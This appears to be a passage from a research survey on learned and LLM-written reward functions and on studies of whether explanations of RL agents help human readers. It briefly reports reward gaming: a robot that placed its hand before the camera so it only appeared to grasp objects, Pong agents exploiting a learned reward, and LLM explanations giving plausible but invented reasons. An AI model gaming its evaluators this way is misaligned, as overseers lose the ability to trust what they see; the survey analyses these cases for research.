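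Researchers can precisely measure a policy's return and its number of leaves, bytes or conditions. These measures can show that one tree is smaller than another and performs as well, but not that anyone understands either tree. Ringer and Tokic leave user studies for future work, as do Emunds and colleagues, and Kohler and colleagues designed their measures to avoid the expense of such studies. Bashir and colleagues, cited by Kohler and colleagues, proposed judging a program by how well a language model can explain it, which also doesn't involve a human reader.

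Tjoa and Guan simulated a fish auction in which bidders submit automated policies and a human inspector is supposed to reject any that would manipulate the price. When half of the bidders used policies that always refused to buy, prices and sales both suffered. Tjoa and Guan argue that an inspector could prevent this if the policies were readable. But they left the inspection out of the simulation, so they did not test whether a person reading the policies would have caught the ones that always refused to buy.

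## Rewards learned from people or written by language models

Even a readable policy usually depends on a reward function, whether it learns from one directly or copies a network that did. Designers don't have to write all of that function by hand. In preference learning, people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm works out a reward that fits their choices. More recently, researchers have had language models write the reward as a program.

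### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never received a written reward. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward. A second neural network, the reward model, supplies that reward.
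2. The program picks pairs of short clips from the agent's recent trajectories. For each pair, a person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices made so far.

The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip. To connect these numbers with people's choices, the method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network gives to the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

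P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the totals R₁ and R₂ are 2 and 1. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Training reduces the cross-entropy, which for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice. The cross-entropy is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71.

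The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability as any other pair with the same difference, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and the program has to set it by rescaling the network's output.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and hired workers took three to five seconds on average to compare them. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the standard reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. In Enduro, a racing game, agents learned more from people than a standard algorithm did from the game's score, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.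 Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so luck may explain some of the differences.

Preference learning is most useful for behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily put into a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show how well people with less expertise would do.

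### What the judge can't see

A reward model can learn only from what people notice in the clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This failure was harder for people to spot than the boat's in CoastRunners, because the robot looked as if it had succeeded. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

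Christiano and colleagues met the same limit when they prepared their robot tasks. The standard rewards penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but nobody can see a torque in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. The owner of a real robot would probably want to restore it, since large forces wear out motors, and would have to write that part of the reward by hand.

A learned reward can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged yet. In one test, researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, using answers computed from the true reward instead of human answers. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training largely prevents this, because the judge sees each new habit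 as it develops. Someone still has to keep watching, as when designing a reward by hand through trial and error, but they no longer have to edit a formula.

### Simplifying a learned reward before reading it

In preference learning, the reward model is itself a neural network, so both the policy and its reward are hard to interpret. A designer can read a hand-written reward formula, even if the formula is wrong.

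Jenner and Gleave proposed a partial remedy in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022). Many rewards share the same best policy, and some are much simpler than others, so their method replaces a learned reward with a simpler equivalent before anyone plots or inspects it. For example, it can add potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

The agent on three squares shows how this works. Suppose a reward model has learned to give 1.1 for a step from far to near, −0.8 for a step back and 2 for the step into the goal. These numbers don't look like a simple goal. Now add shaping with a potential of 2 on the far square, 1 on the near square and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.9:

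far to near: 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 = 0

near to far: −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0

near to goal: 2 + 0 − 1 = 1

The simplified reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which anyone can check against what they wanted. Jenner and Gleave reported that simplified rewards were often much easier to understand than the originals. But, as with any shaping, the simplified and original rewards are equivalent only for an agent that finds the best policy. A plot is also less useful when the reward depends on thousands of pixels instead of three squares.

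### How Eureka writes a reward

When a language model writes the reward as code, there is no second network to interpret. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a search around GPT-4 that works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the agent can observe and do. It also receives some general tips on writing rewards.
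2. It writes 16 reward functions, each made up of separate named components.
3. The program trains an agent on every reward function that runs without errors.
4. It scores each agent on a task metric and keeps the reward function behind the best one.
5. It sends GPT-4 that reward function, along with the metric and the value of each component at several points during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions.

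The search stops after five rounds. The feedback includes advice an experienced designer might give, such as telling GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop a reward component that hardly changes during training, because the agent isn't learning from it. When the feedback omitted the component values, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, and compared its rewards with those that each benchmark's creators had written. Eureka's rewards did as well or better on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in the other. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues describe this total of 24 tasks, or 83 per cent, as outperforming human experts, although the count appears to include ties. The average improvement was 52 per cent on a scale where the human reward sets the unit.

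All agents used training settings that suited the human-written rewards, which should have helped those rewards. But Eureka's search used the same algorithm and settings as the final test, so its rewards may be overfitted to them, as Booth and colleagues found with hand-tuned rewards.

Code that a person can read still needs careful reading. In an example that Ma and colleagues use to show how GPT-4 revises a reward, a robot hand has to turn an object, and the new version includes an "angular velocity penalty". If the object spins faster than 0.5, the reward falls by

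0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5, so it almost disappears as the object spins faster, which is the opposite of what its name suggests. The search might not remove such a term, because it selects reward functions by their scores, not by whether each component makes sense. A designer could find this problem by calculating two values, but it would be harder to find in a learned reward network.

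### The metric behind the search

Eureka can't choose between candidates without a task metric. The benchmarks supplied one for every task. For opening a cabinet, for instance, the metric is whether the robot moves the door past a position of 0.39. A metric is usually easier to write than a reward because the agent doesn't learn from it, so it can be sparse. But if the metric leaves out something the designer wants, the search has 80 chances to find a reward that exploits the omission.

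The metric for the humanoid running task measures only how far forward the robot moves at each step, so it can miss problems with how the robot runs. In another version of the search, a person described what was wrong with the robot's running, and GPT-4 used those comments to revise the reward. Twenty people compared videos of the resulting robot with videos of the one that had done best on the metric. A large majority preferred the robot trained with the comments, even though it ran a little more slowly, and Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

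The metric may also make up for a poor description. In the two-handed benchmark, the official description of a door-opening task is to close an open door, and that of a door-closing task is to open a closed one. Eureka used these descriptions unchanged, so if the search succeeded on such tasks, the code, the task's name and the metric probably contributed more than the descriptions.

People can also contribute by writing the first reward themselves. On several two-handed tasks, a search that started from the human reward did better than both the human reward alone and Eureka's usual search, even where the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the mistakes people made in Hungry Thirsty, but it is still a hypothesis because the experiment didn't separate the two skills.

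### Searching a tree of reward functions

At each round, Eureka continues from the best candidate and forgets most of the others. A reward function that scores badly at first may need only one more change, however. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, therefore keep every candidate in a tree, with each new reward function attached to the one it came from. To decide which to develop next, the program moves down the tree by choosing the branch with the highest value of

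q + λ × (√(2 ln(Nₚ + 1) / N) + v)

Here q is the branch's value, scaled from 0 to 1 and based on the metrics of the branch and its descendants. N is the number of times the search has visited the branch, Nₚ is the same count for its parent, and v reflects the language model's estimate of whether the reward could train an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

Suppose a parent has nine visits and v is ignored. If one branch has q = 1 and six visits, and another has q = 0.2 and one visit, they score 1.88 and 2.35 when λ = 1, so the program explores the less-visited branch. When λ has fallen to 0.1, they score 1.09 and 0.41, and the program returns to the branch with the higher q. The language model may then change the structure of the chosen reward, adjust its weights, borrow parts from high-scoring rewards elsewhere, analyze the sequence of changes that led to it, or write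 a deliberately different one.

Gao and colleagues compared the method with Eureka on 17 tasks, allowing both the same number of reward functions. For seven of these tasks, they report an average score, scaled so that training on the sparse task metric scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. One task, opening a cabinet, strongly affects that average. The human reward reached a success rate of only 0.11 on this task and the sparse reward 0.04, so a success rate of 0.79 becomes a score of 10.7. The last two columns show the averages without this task, calculated from the published results.

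| Language model | Eureka, seven tasks | RF-Agent, seven tasks | Eureka, without the cabinet | RF-Agent, without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent is ahead in every column, but with the stronger model its lead over Eureka is much smaller when the cabinet task is excluded. The choice of search method seems to matter more when the language model is weak. With GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's average was below that of the human rewards, and on three of the two-handed tasks its success rate was less than half theirs. RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human rewards on those three tasks. RF-Agent still needs a task metric and, like Eureka, has to train an agent on each new reward function.

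### Judging races without a metric

Ordinary driving has no agreed metric. Racing is simpler, but a good racing driver also has to follow the rules and treat other drivers fairly. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025; not the Ma who led the work on Eureka) tried to design a reward for such a driver in the game Gran Turismo 7 without using a metric during the search. They asked for an agent that wins races, obeys the usual rules and shows good sportsmanship.

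In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. The program kept the five that agreed most closely with earlier judgements, measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient, and trained an agent on each. A vision-language model then compared every pair of agents using video and recorded driving data. The program ranked the agents with the Bradley–Terry model, and one of the researchers watched the top-ranked agent and wrote comments for the next round.

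The team compared the results with GT Sophy, a racing agent that can beat top human players. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over time. Each agent started last in a field of 20 cars and raced for four laps. An agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The team ran the whole search ten times for each version.

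| Version of the search | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents trained per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent trained per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents trained per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments made the clearest difference. Without them, most of the final agents spent too much time off the track or in contact with other cars. The system can do much of the work of writing the reward, but someone still has to watch the agent and criticize its driving. The results also cover only one car on one track, and the limits on contact and time off the track are only a rough measure of sportsmanship.

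To check the automatic judge, the Gran Turismo team asked ten people who knew the game to compare some of the same agents. The vision-language model agreed with them 74 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 79 per cent. When the model was given only the video, as the people were, its agreement fell to 63 per cent, against the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With only the driving data it reached 71 per cent, so most of its success came from that data rather than the video.

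The filter that chose five rewards out of ten probably contributed little. The researchers found that it needed about 100 comparisons to predict later preferences comfortably better than chance, and each search collected ten per round.

Most of the generated rewards were also versions of the same formula. When the researchers adjusted the weights of each one to match the best reward as closely as possible, the average correlation with that reward was nearly 1. GPT-4o had found useful components, but the searches differed in how well they weighted them. Soft-TAC directly addresses the weighting.

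### Following the instruction as well as reaching the goal

A single score can't show how an agent succeeded. If one robot pushes a package to its destination and another throws it there, a metric that checks only the package's final position gives both the same score. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, to examine the agent's behaviour and revise the reward accordingly.

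The RDA system first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward component for each. After training, GPT-5 uses several videos of each agent to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 then rewrites any unclear subtasks and changes the code to fix the failures it described.

In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. An early version pushed the package by leaning on it with its body. GPT-5 scored its hand contact at 0.5, then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package forward by the contact value of whichever hand touched the package less. The robot now earns nothing for moving the package unless both hands are on it. Its success rate reached 100 per cent early in the search, while its score for following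 the instruction rose more slowly, from 0.30 to 0.68.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how well each agent followed its instruction, and the simulator checked whether the agent reached the goal.

| Reward | Tabletop: instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
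| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 or 0.25 | 0.05 or 0.08 |
| Human, sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The dense rewards designed by people did badly on the humanoid tasks by both sets of figures in the paper, the lower ones in a chart and the higher ones in the text. But the benchmark had no instructions for these tasks, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. The people who designed the benchmark's rewards had therefore never seen the requirement to keep in contact with the package.

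Eureka succeeded more often than RDA on the humanoid tasks, but frequently in ways that broke the instruction, such as throwing the package. If the package's contents can survive being thrown, Eureka's higher success rate may matter more than following the instruction.

The comparison also favours RDA because it selects rewards using a vision-language model's judgements, and the results are then rated by another vision-language model. No people rated the videos. The Gran Turismo team also used GPT-4.1, and found that its judgements matched people's only 63 per cent of the time when it was given just video. Rating a robot with a package may be easier than comparing racing drivers, so that figure doesn't apply directly here, but it is a good reason to repeat the test with human judges. The difference between pushing and throwing, at least, is easy to see.

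A further experiment supports the idea that the improvement comes from watching the agent. On two of the tasks, the researchers started with Eureka and added parts of RDA one at a time. Visual analysis raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Dividing the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but hardly changed the instruction score. The rewards for different subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it at the basket.

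### Writing the robot's program instead of its reward

A language model can also write the policy instead of the reward. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), coding agents write a program that controls a robot arm, run it in simulation, read a report of what happened and edit the program. This process uses no reinforcement learning, and the resulting policy is code, like the programmatic policies that drive cars in TORCS.

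The study tests what kind of feedback helps a language model correct its work, although it doesn't cover reward writing. Agents that received one report per attempt succeeded 25 per cent of the time on average over five tasks. When the report covered each meaningful step, such as locating an object or grasping it, the average rose to 52 per cent. The biggest gain was in hanging up a wrench, where success rose from 7 to 90 per cent. With one report per attempt, the agent kept editing the final movement, although the error was in an earlier estimate of the wrench's position. In packing syringes, where the final scene showed what was wrong, one report per attempt worked better, with 90 per cent success against 50.

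These results are consistent with RDA's gains from describing failures in detail, but they also show that the method still relies on human work. In another part of the study, people supplied expert routines for each task. With these routines, Claude Opus 5 at one setting improved from 41 to 81 per cent after two rounds of feedback, while programs written by people reached 82 per cent. GPT-6 Astra started at 43 per cent with the same routines and reached only 48.

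### Where the work goes

Each method does some of the designer's work but leaves or creates other work. The number of agents trained is for one search, and several studies ran more than one per task.

| Method | What people provide | What decides which behaviour is better | Agents trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 700 to 5,500 comparisons | People | 1 |
| Eureka | Task description, simulator code, metric | The metric | Up to 80 |
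| RF-Agent | Task description, simulator code, metric | The metric, with the model's own estimate | Up to 80 or 512 |
| Gran Turismo search | Task description, list of game variables, comments | A vision-language model | 20, plus the final agent |
| RDA | Instruction, simulator | A vision-language model | 20 or 40 |

Describing the environment is easy when a simulator's code is short and tidy. Gran Turismo's code is not, so the Gran Turismo team gave GPT-4o a list of variables with names, types and comments. They acknowledge that preparing the list took effort but don't report how long it took. For a robot that works outside a simulator, someone would first have to build a simulator or find another way to train dozens of agents safely.

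Only Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of both human labour and computing. For an Atari game in 2017, they estimated about $25 for a day on a rented machine and $36 for five hours of comparisons at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit, because computing already cost nearly as much as the labour. The labour would cost far more if a doctor or a racing expert had to make the comparisons.

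The search relies more on computing in Gran Turismo. A full training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search trains each candidate for a fifth as long, or about two days, so 20 candidates need about 40 days on that equipment, or eight days if five train at once. Training the final agent takes another ten days. The researcher only has to watch one agent per round and write some comments. A company with spare machines might gladly use the search, but a small laboratory might find it cheaper to have an engineer adjust the weights.

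These studies don't show how many hours of design work the methods save. They compare the generated rewards with ones that experts had already written, and they don't report how long the experts took or how many agents they trained. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty sessions tried about four rewards each, whereas one Eureka search can try 80. Some of Eureka's advantage may come from more attempts, and a fair test would give engineers as many training runs as Eureka gets and the same statistics after each one.

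The most direct way to reduce the amount of training is to reject bad rewards before it starts. Lee and colleagues suggest having the language model criticise its own proposed rewards. The filter in the Gran Turismo search also tried to reject bad rewards early, and it might work with a larger collection of comparisons from earlier projects. Those comparisons would need to come from a judge that shares people's preferences, but people disagreed with each other about one time in five on the racing videos.

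## Whether explanations help the people who read them

Only a study with readers can show whether people learn anything from saliency maps, decision trees or rewards written as code. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict an agent's next action, describe how it decides, pick it out from other agents, find a fault in it, or correct its reward. They have also asked people whether they find an explanation satisfying or trust the agent.

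Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on another. Someone who has watched the boat in CoastRunners for a minute can predict that it will keep circling without knowing that its reward is at fault. A designer who has found the fault may still not know what reward to write instead. A plausible but false explanation of the circling could still satisfy a reader.

### Splitting a value into its parts

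An agent that picks the action with the highest Q compares single numbers, which don't show why one action scores higher than another. Reward decomposition keeps the reward in labelled parts, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. If Rᵢ is the reward of type i, then

R(s, a) = Σ Rᵢ(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

where both sums run over all the types. The second line follows from the first because a return is itself a sum of rewards. The agent learns a separate Qᵢ for each type and adds them up to choose an action. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can attack an enemy fort or an enemy tank:

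| Type of reward | Attack the fort | Attack the tank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemies | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| Enemies destroyed | 50 | 80 | −30 |
| Damage to allies | −40 | −45 | +5 |
| Total | 70 | 65 | +5 |

The totals show only that the agent will attack the fort. The parts show that the two attacks are equally good against enemies, so the choice depends on expected damage to allies. They also show that the agent expects to lose at least 40 points from damage to allies, but not why, since neither attack touches an ally.

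When the reward is divided into parts, the agent chooses an action by adding up the reward it expects from each part. Unlike saliency maps, these expected rewards can't misrepresent what produced the decision. However, they don't show where the expectations come from, and the designer has to divide up the reward before training.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, displayed the parts as bar charts and tested them on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four objects at each decision. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw its choice, along with any explanation their group received. At the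 end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Going by the published statistics, this difference accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the two groups' scores. When the researchers compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, the bars accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave about 2 per cent, which was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

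Reward bars and saliency maps seemed to help people notice different things about the agent. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Eight people also noticed that the agent, as in the invented example, predicted heavy losses from hitting its allies, although it never seemed to attack them when it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced this fault to the training algorithm, SARSA. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, but SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random during training. If one of the four objects is an ally, an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time will hit it by accident about once in 40 decisions. The random actions stopped after training,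 but the estimates still included the losses they had caused.

All eight people who mentioned the fault had seen the reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 250, although the researchers singled out this observation from 18 kinds they had looked for. About 60 people saw the bars, so most of those who could have noticed the fault didn't mention it. Noticing the fault also doesn't show how to repair it. A designer who saw these exaggerated losses might reduce the penalty for hitting allies, even though the training algorithm, not the reward, caused the exaggeration.

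### When more explanation makes prediction worse

In the same study, people who saw both explanations had no such advantage in predicting what the agent would do. When the agent's choice was obvious, at least three-quarters of the people without an explanation predicted it correctly. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did worse than guessing. At three other decisions, people with no explanation did best and people with both did worst. One person without an explanation correctly assumed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen.

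People given both explanations also timed out 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) had also found that saliency maps did not improve predictions. People could match maps that highlighted objects to the right scenes from Pacman, but they predicted the agent's moves just as well from plain screenshots. So even a map that passes the technical tests researchers have proposed may add little to what a person can already see.

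The difficulty of a prediction task also depends on how many actions are possible. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares the results from this four-choice game with those from a task with 144 possible actions. Random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time in the first and 0.7 per cent in the second, so an accuracy of 30 per cent would be only slightly better than chance in the four-choice game but far better than chance in the other task.

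### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain from an action but not how the action leads to that gain. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this for an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine measurements of the state. A person first draws a graph of causes and effects, such as supply depots supporting a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. During training, a program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's recorded experience.

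Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The program compares the actual state, where the agent has one depot, with a state where it has three and a barracks would have been the better choice. It keeps only the differences and adds the final goal. It then explains that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

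These explanations are post hoc, so they may be wrong. Madumal and colleagues checked how well the estimated effects predicted the agent's actions. The best version was right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but only 72.1 per cent in Lunar Lander and 56.9 per cent for a simulated two-legged walker. Good results with readers in StarCraft may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

In the reader study, 120 people hired online, 30 for each kind of explanation, watched clips of the agent and could ask why it did or didn't take an action. They then predicted what it would do next in eight new clips. Each person took part for about 40 minutes.

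| Explanation | Correct predictions out of eight |
|---|---|
| None | 4.24 |
| Which quantity the action is likely to increase | 4.47 |
| Causal, with extra detail | 5.05 |
| Causal | 5.45 |

The causal explanations led to 1.2 more correct predictions than no explanation (p = 0.005), and 1.0 more than the simpler explanation (p = 0.035). The more detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation.

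People also rated the causal explanations as more satisfying than the simpler ones. Their predictions had improved, but they did not report understanding the agent significantly better, nor did they trust it significantly more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case an explanation that increased trust would have misled people.

### Summaries of a whole policy

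Someone who reads explanations of single actions still has to work out the overall policy. A policy summary tries to present the whole policy at once. HIGHLIGHTS (Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, 2018) makes a video from clips of important moments, and one version also selects the clips for variety. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) reports that earlier studies found that such videos help people predict an agent's behaviour and assess its abilities, but that people's conclusions depend heavily on which clips they see.

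SySLLM replaces the video with text. A program describes in words what the agent observes and does over 50 episodes, and GPT-4 Turbo summarises the descriptions. In one summary, an agent with a narrow field of view follows the right-hand wall and turns when it meets an obstacle.

Admoni and colleagues compared text and video summaries using agents that had to find a key and unlock a door on a small grid. The 192 participants who remained after exclusions each watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5 per cent preferred it.

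Each participant then saw either text or video summaries and matched each one to one of three short videos of different agents. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, but the difference between the two was not significant for any of the three agents. With about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. For the agent with the narrow view, people who read the text summaries were significantly more confident in their answers than people who watched the video summaries, but not significantly more accurate.

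The participants' comments suggest one reason for this confidence. Some said the text explained why the agent acted as it did, and one thought it described the code the agent was using. But GPT-4 Turbo was given only descriptions of the agent's behaviour and rewards, not access to the network, so any reason in the summary was inferred from those descriptions.

To check for invented content, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to watch the agents and write their own summaries. The students then judged points in the generated summaries that they hadn't mentioned themselves. Each point scored 1 if a student agreed with it, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.82, but none of the students who judged one agent agreed that it frequently checks for walls. Some rejected points may still have been true, because the students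 watched only about two minutes of video and GPT-4 Turbo had a record of 50 episodes. The check also doesn't test whether a summary gives the right reasons for the behaviour.

### Explaining a decision from a distilled tree

A language model is less free to invent reasons for a decision if it has to work from a record of how the decision might have been made. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil the agent's policy into a decision tree. To explain an action, they write out the tests that lead to it in the tree as text and ask a language model to base its explanation on them.

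They tried this with simulated rescue workers, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims. Some of these agents dealt with rubble or victims as soon as they found them, while others searched every room first. In some states, both kinds of agent would make the same move. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 20 such cases, ten with the engineer and ten with the medic, all using agents that searched first. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 per cent of the cases when it had the path through the tree, but in none when it had only examples of the agent's behaviour or no information about the policy. It tended to assume that the agent would start rescue work at once, as a sensible person might expect, although these agents searched every room first.

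In the reader study, 29 university students predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations based on the tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples of behaviour. The results did not differ significantly from those with explanations written by a human expert.

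The students also read some paths through the tree as plain text, without a language model's explanation. This tested the kind of readable rule that a policy tree provides, and the students did badly with it. Their odds of a correct prediction were about 18 times as high with the language model's explanations as with the bare path. If half of all predictions were right without any explanation, the published ratios imply about 80 per cent would be right with the language model's explanations and 18 per cent with the bare path. These percentages are rough, and Zhang and colleagues report no direct test of the bare path against no explanation. But the results show no sign that reading the rule helped, and it may have misled people.

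One possible reason is that the path contains only the tests relevant to the current action, while the students had to predict the next action. An engineer who knew the domain and could see the whole tree might do much better. Still, a person who can follow every test in a policy may not have a useful idea of what the agent will do.

### Whether readers notice invented reasons

Zhang and colleagues also asked the students to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors. The students also didn't prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on examples of behaviour, although they predicted far better with them. In interviews, some students said they knew that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of some other agent.

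Someone other than the reader therefore has to check the explanation. One approach is to hide information that might let a language model repeat a familiar account. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (2026), Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues asked three language models to explain failed landings in Lunar Lander, which was probably in the models' training data. They then removed the task's name and reversed the order of the measurements. The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, but scored as well or better on other qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure, including correctness.

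This pattern would make sense if GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied partly on information about Lunar Lander from their training. But it could also arise because a model that isn't given the agent's goal, which was to land, lacks information it legitimately needs. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 itself did the scoring, with one of the researchers checking its scores. No readers took part, so "helpfulness" here means GPT-5's estimate of what would help a person.

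In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead train the explaining model with reinforcement learning. The model is given the events that led up to an agent's decision but not the decision itself, so it can't succeed just by restating it. Other language models use the explanation to estimate how likely each possible decision is, and a further network turns these estimates into a reward. The reward is higher when the true decision is judged likely. Yang, Zeng and colleagues report that human evaluators also rated the explanations highly.

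However, this reward measures whether a reader can infer the decision, not whether the reasons are true. If a boat turns left to hit a target, an explanation that it is avoiding rocks on the right could earn as much as the true one.

### Telling people what a robot has not learned

In the studies above, people received explanations of a policy but did not have to change anything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested whether an explanation helps people correct a reward. A person shows their robot arm how to carry a mug across a table by guiding the arm by hand. The arm should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and a person. The reward is a weighted sum of these four features, and the robot has to work out the weights from the demonstrations.

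If a person's demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on the mug. Merker and colleagues express this by assuming that the probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

where φ is the total of a feature along the movement, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how closely they attended to it while demonstrating. If β is zero for the laptop, that term vanishes whatever the value of θ, so the demonstration provides no information about how much the laptop matters. Lava dropped out of inverse reward design in the same way.

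The method compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it would vary in simulation if the person were attending to it. It then identifies the feature that probably received too little attention, with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and prompts the person for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives a high β to the identified feature and a low β to the others, and it does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

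Twelve people, most with some experience of robots, gave new demonstrations on a real robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it first carried out the task as it had learned it so far (a rollout). In the third, it named the missing feature. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward in the test set.

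Naming the feature raised the result by 0.021 on average, while the result fell by 0.018 when people received no guidance and by 0.016 when they saw a rollout. These differences are statistically significant but small, and they depend largely on how the demonstrations were weighted (the values of β). With equal weights for all demonstrations, the result after naming the feature fell by 0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. With the special weights applied in every condition, the three no longer differed significantly. So the demonstrations themselves may have been only slightly better. The explanation helped mainly by letting the robot assume that people had attended to the named feature.

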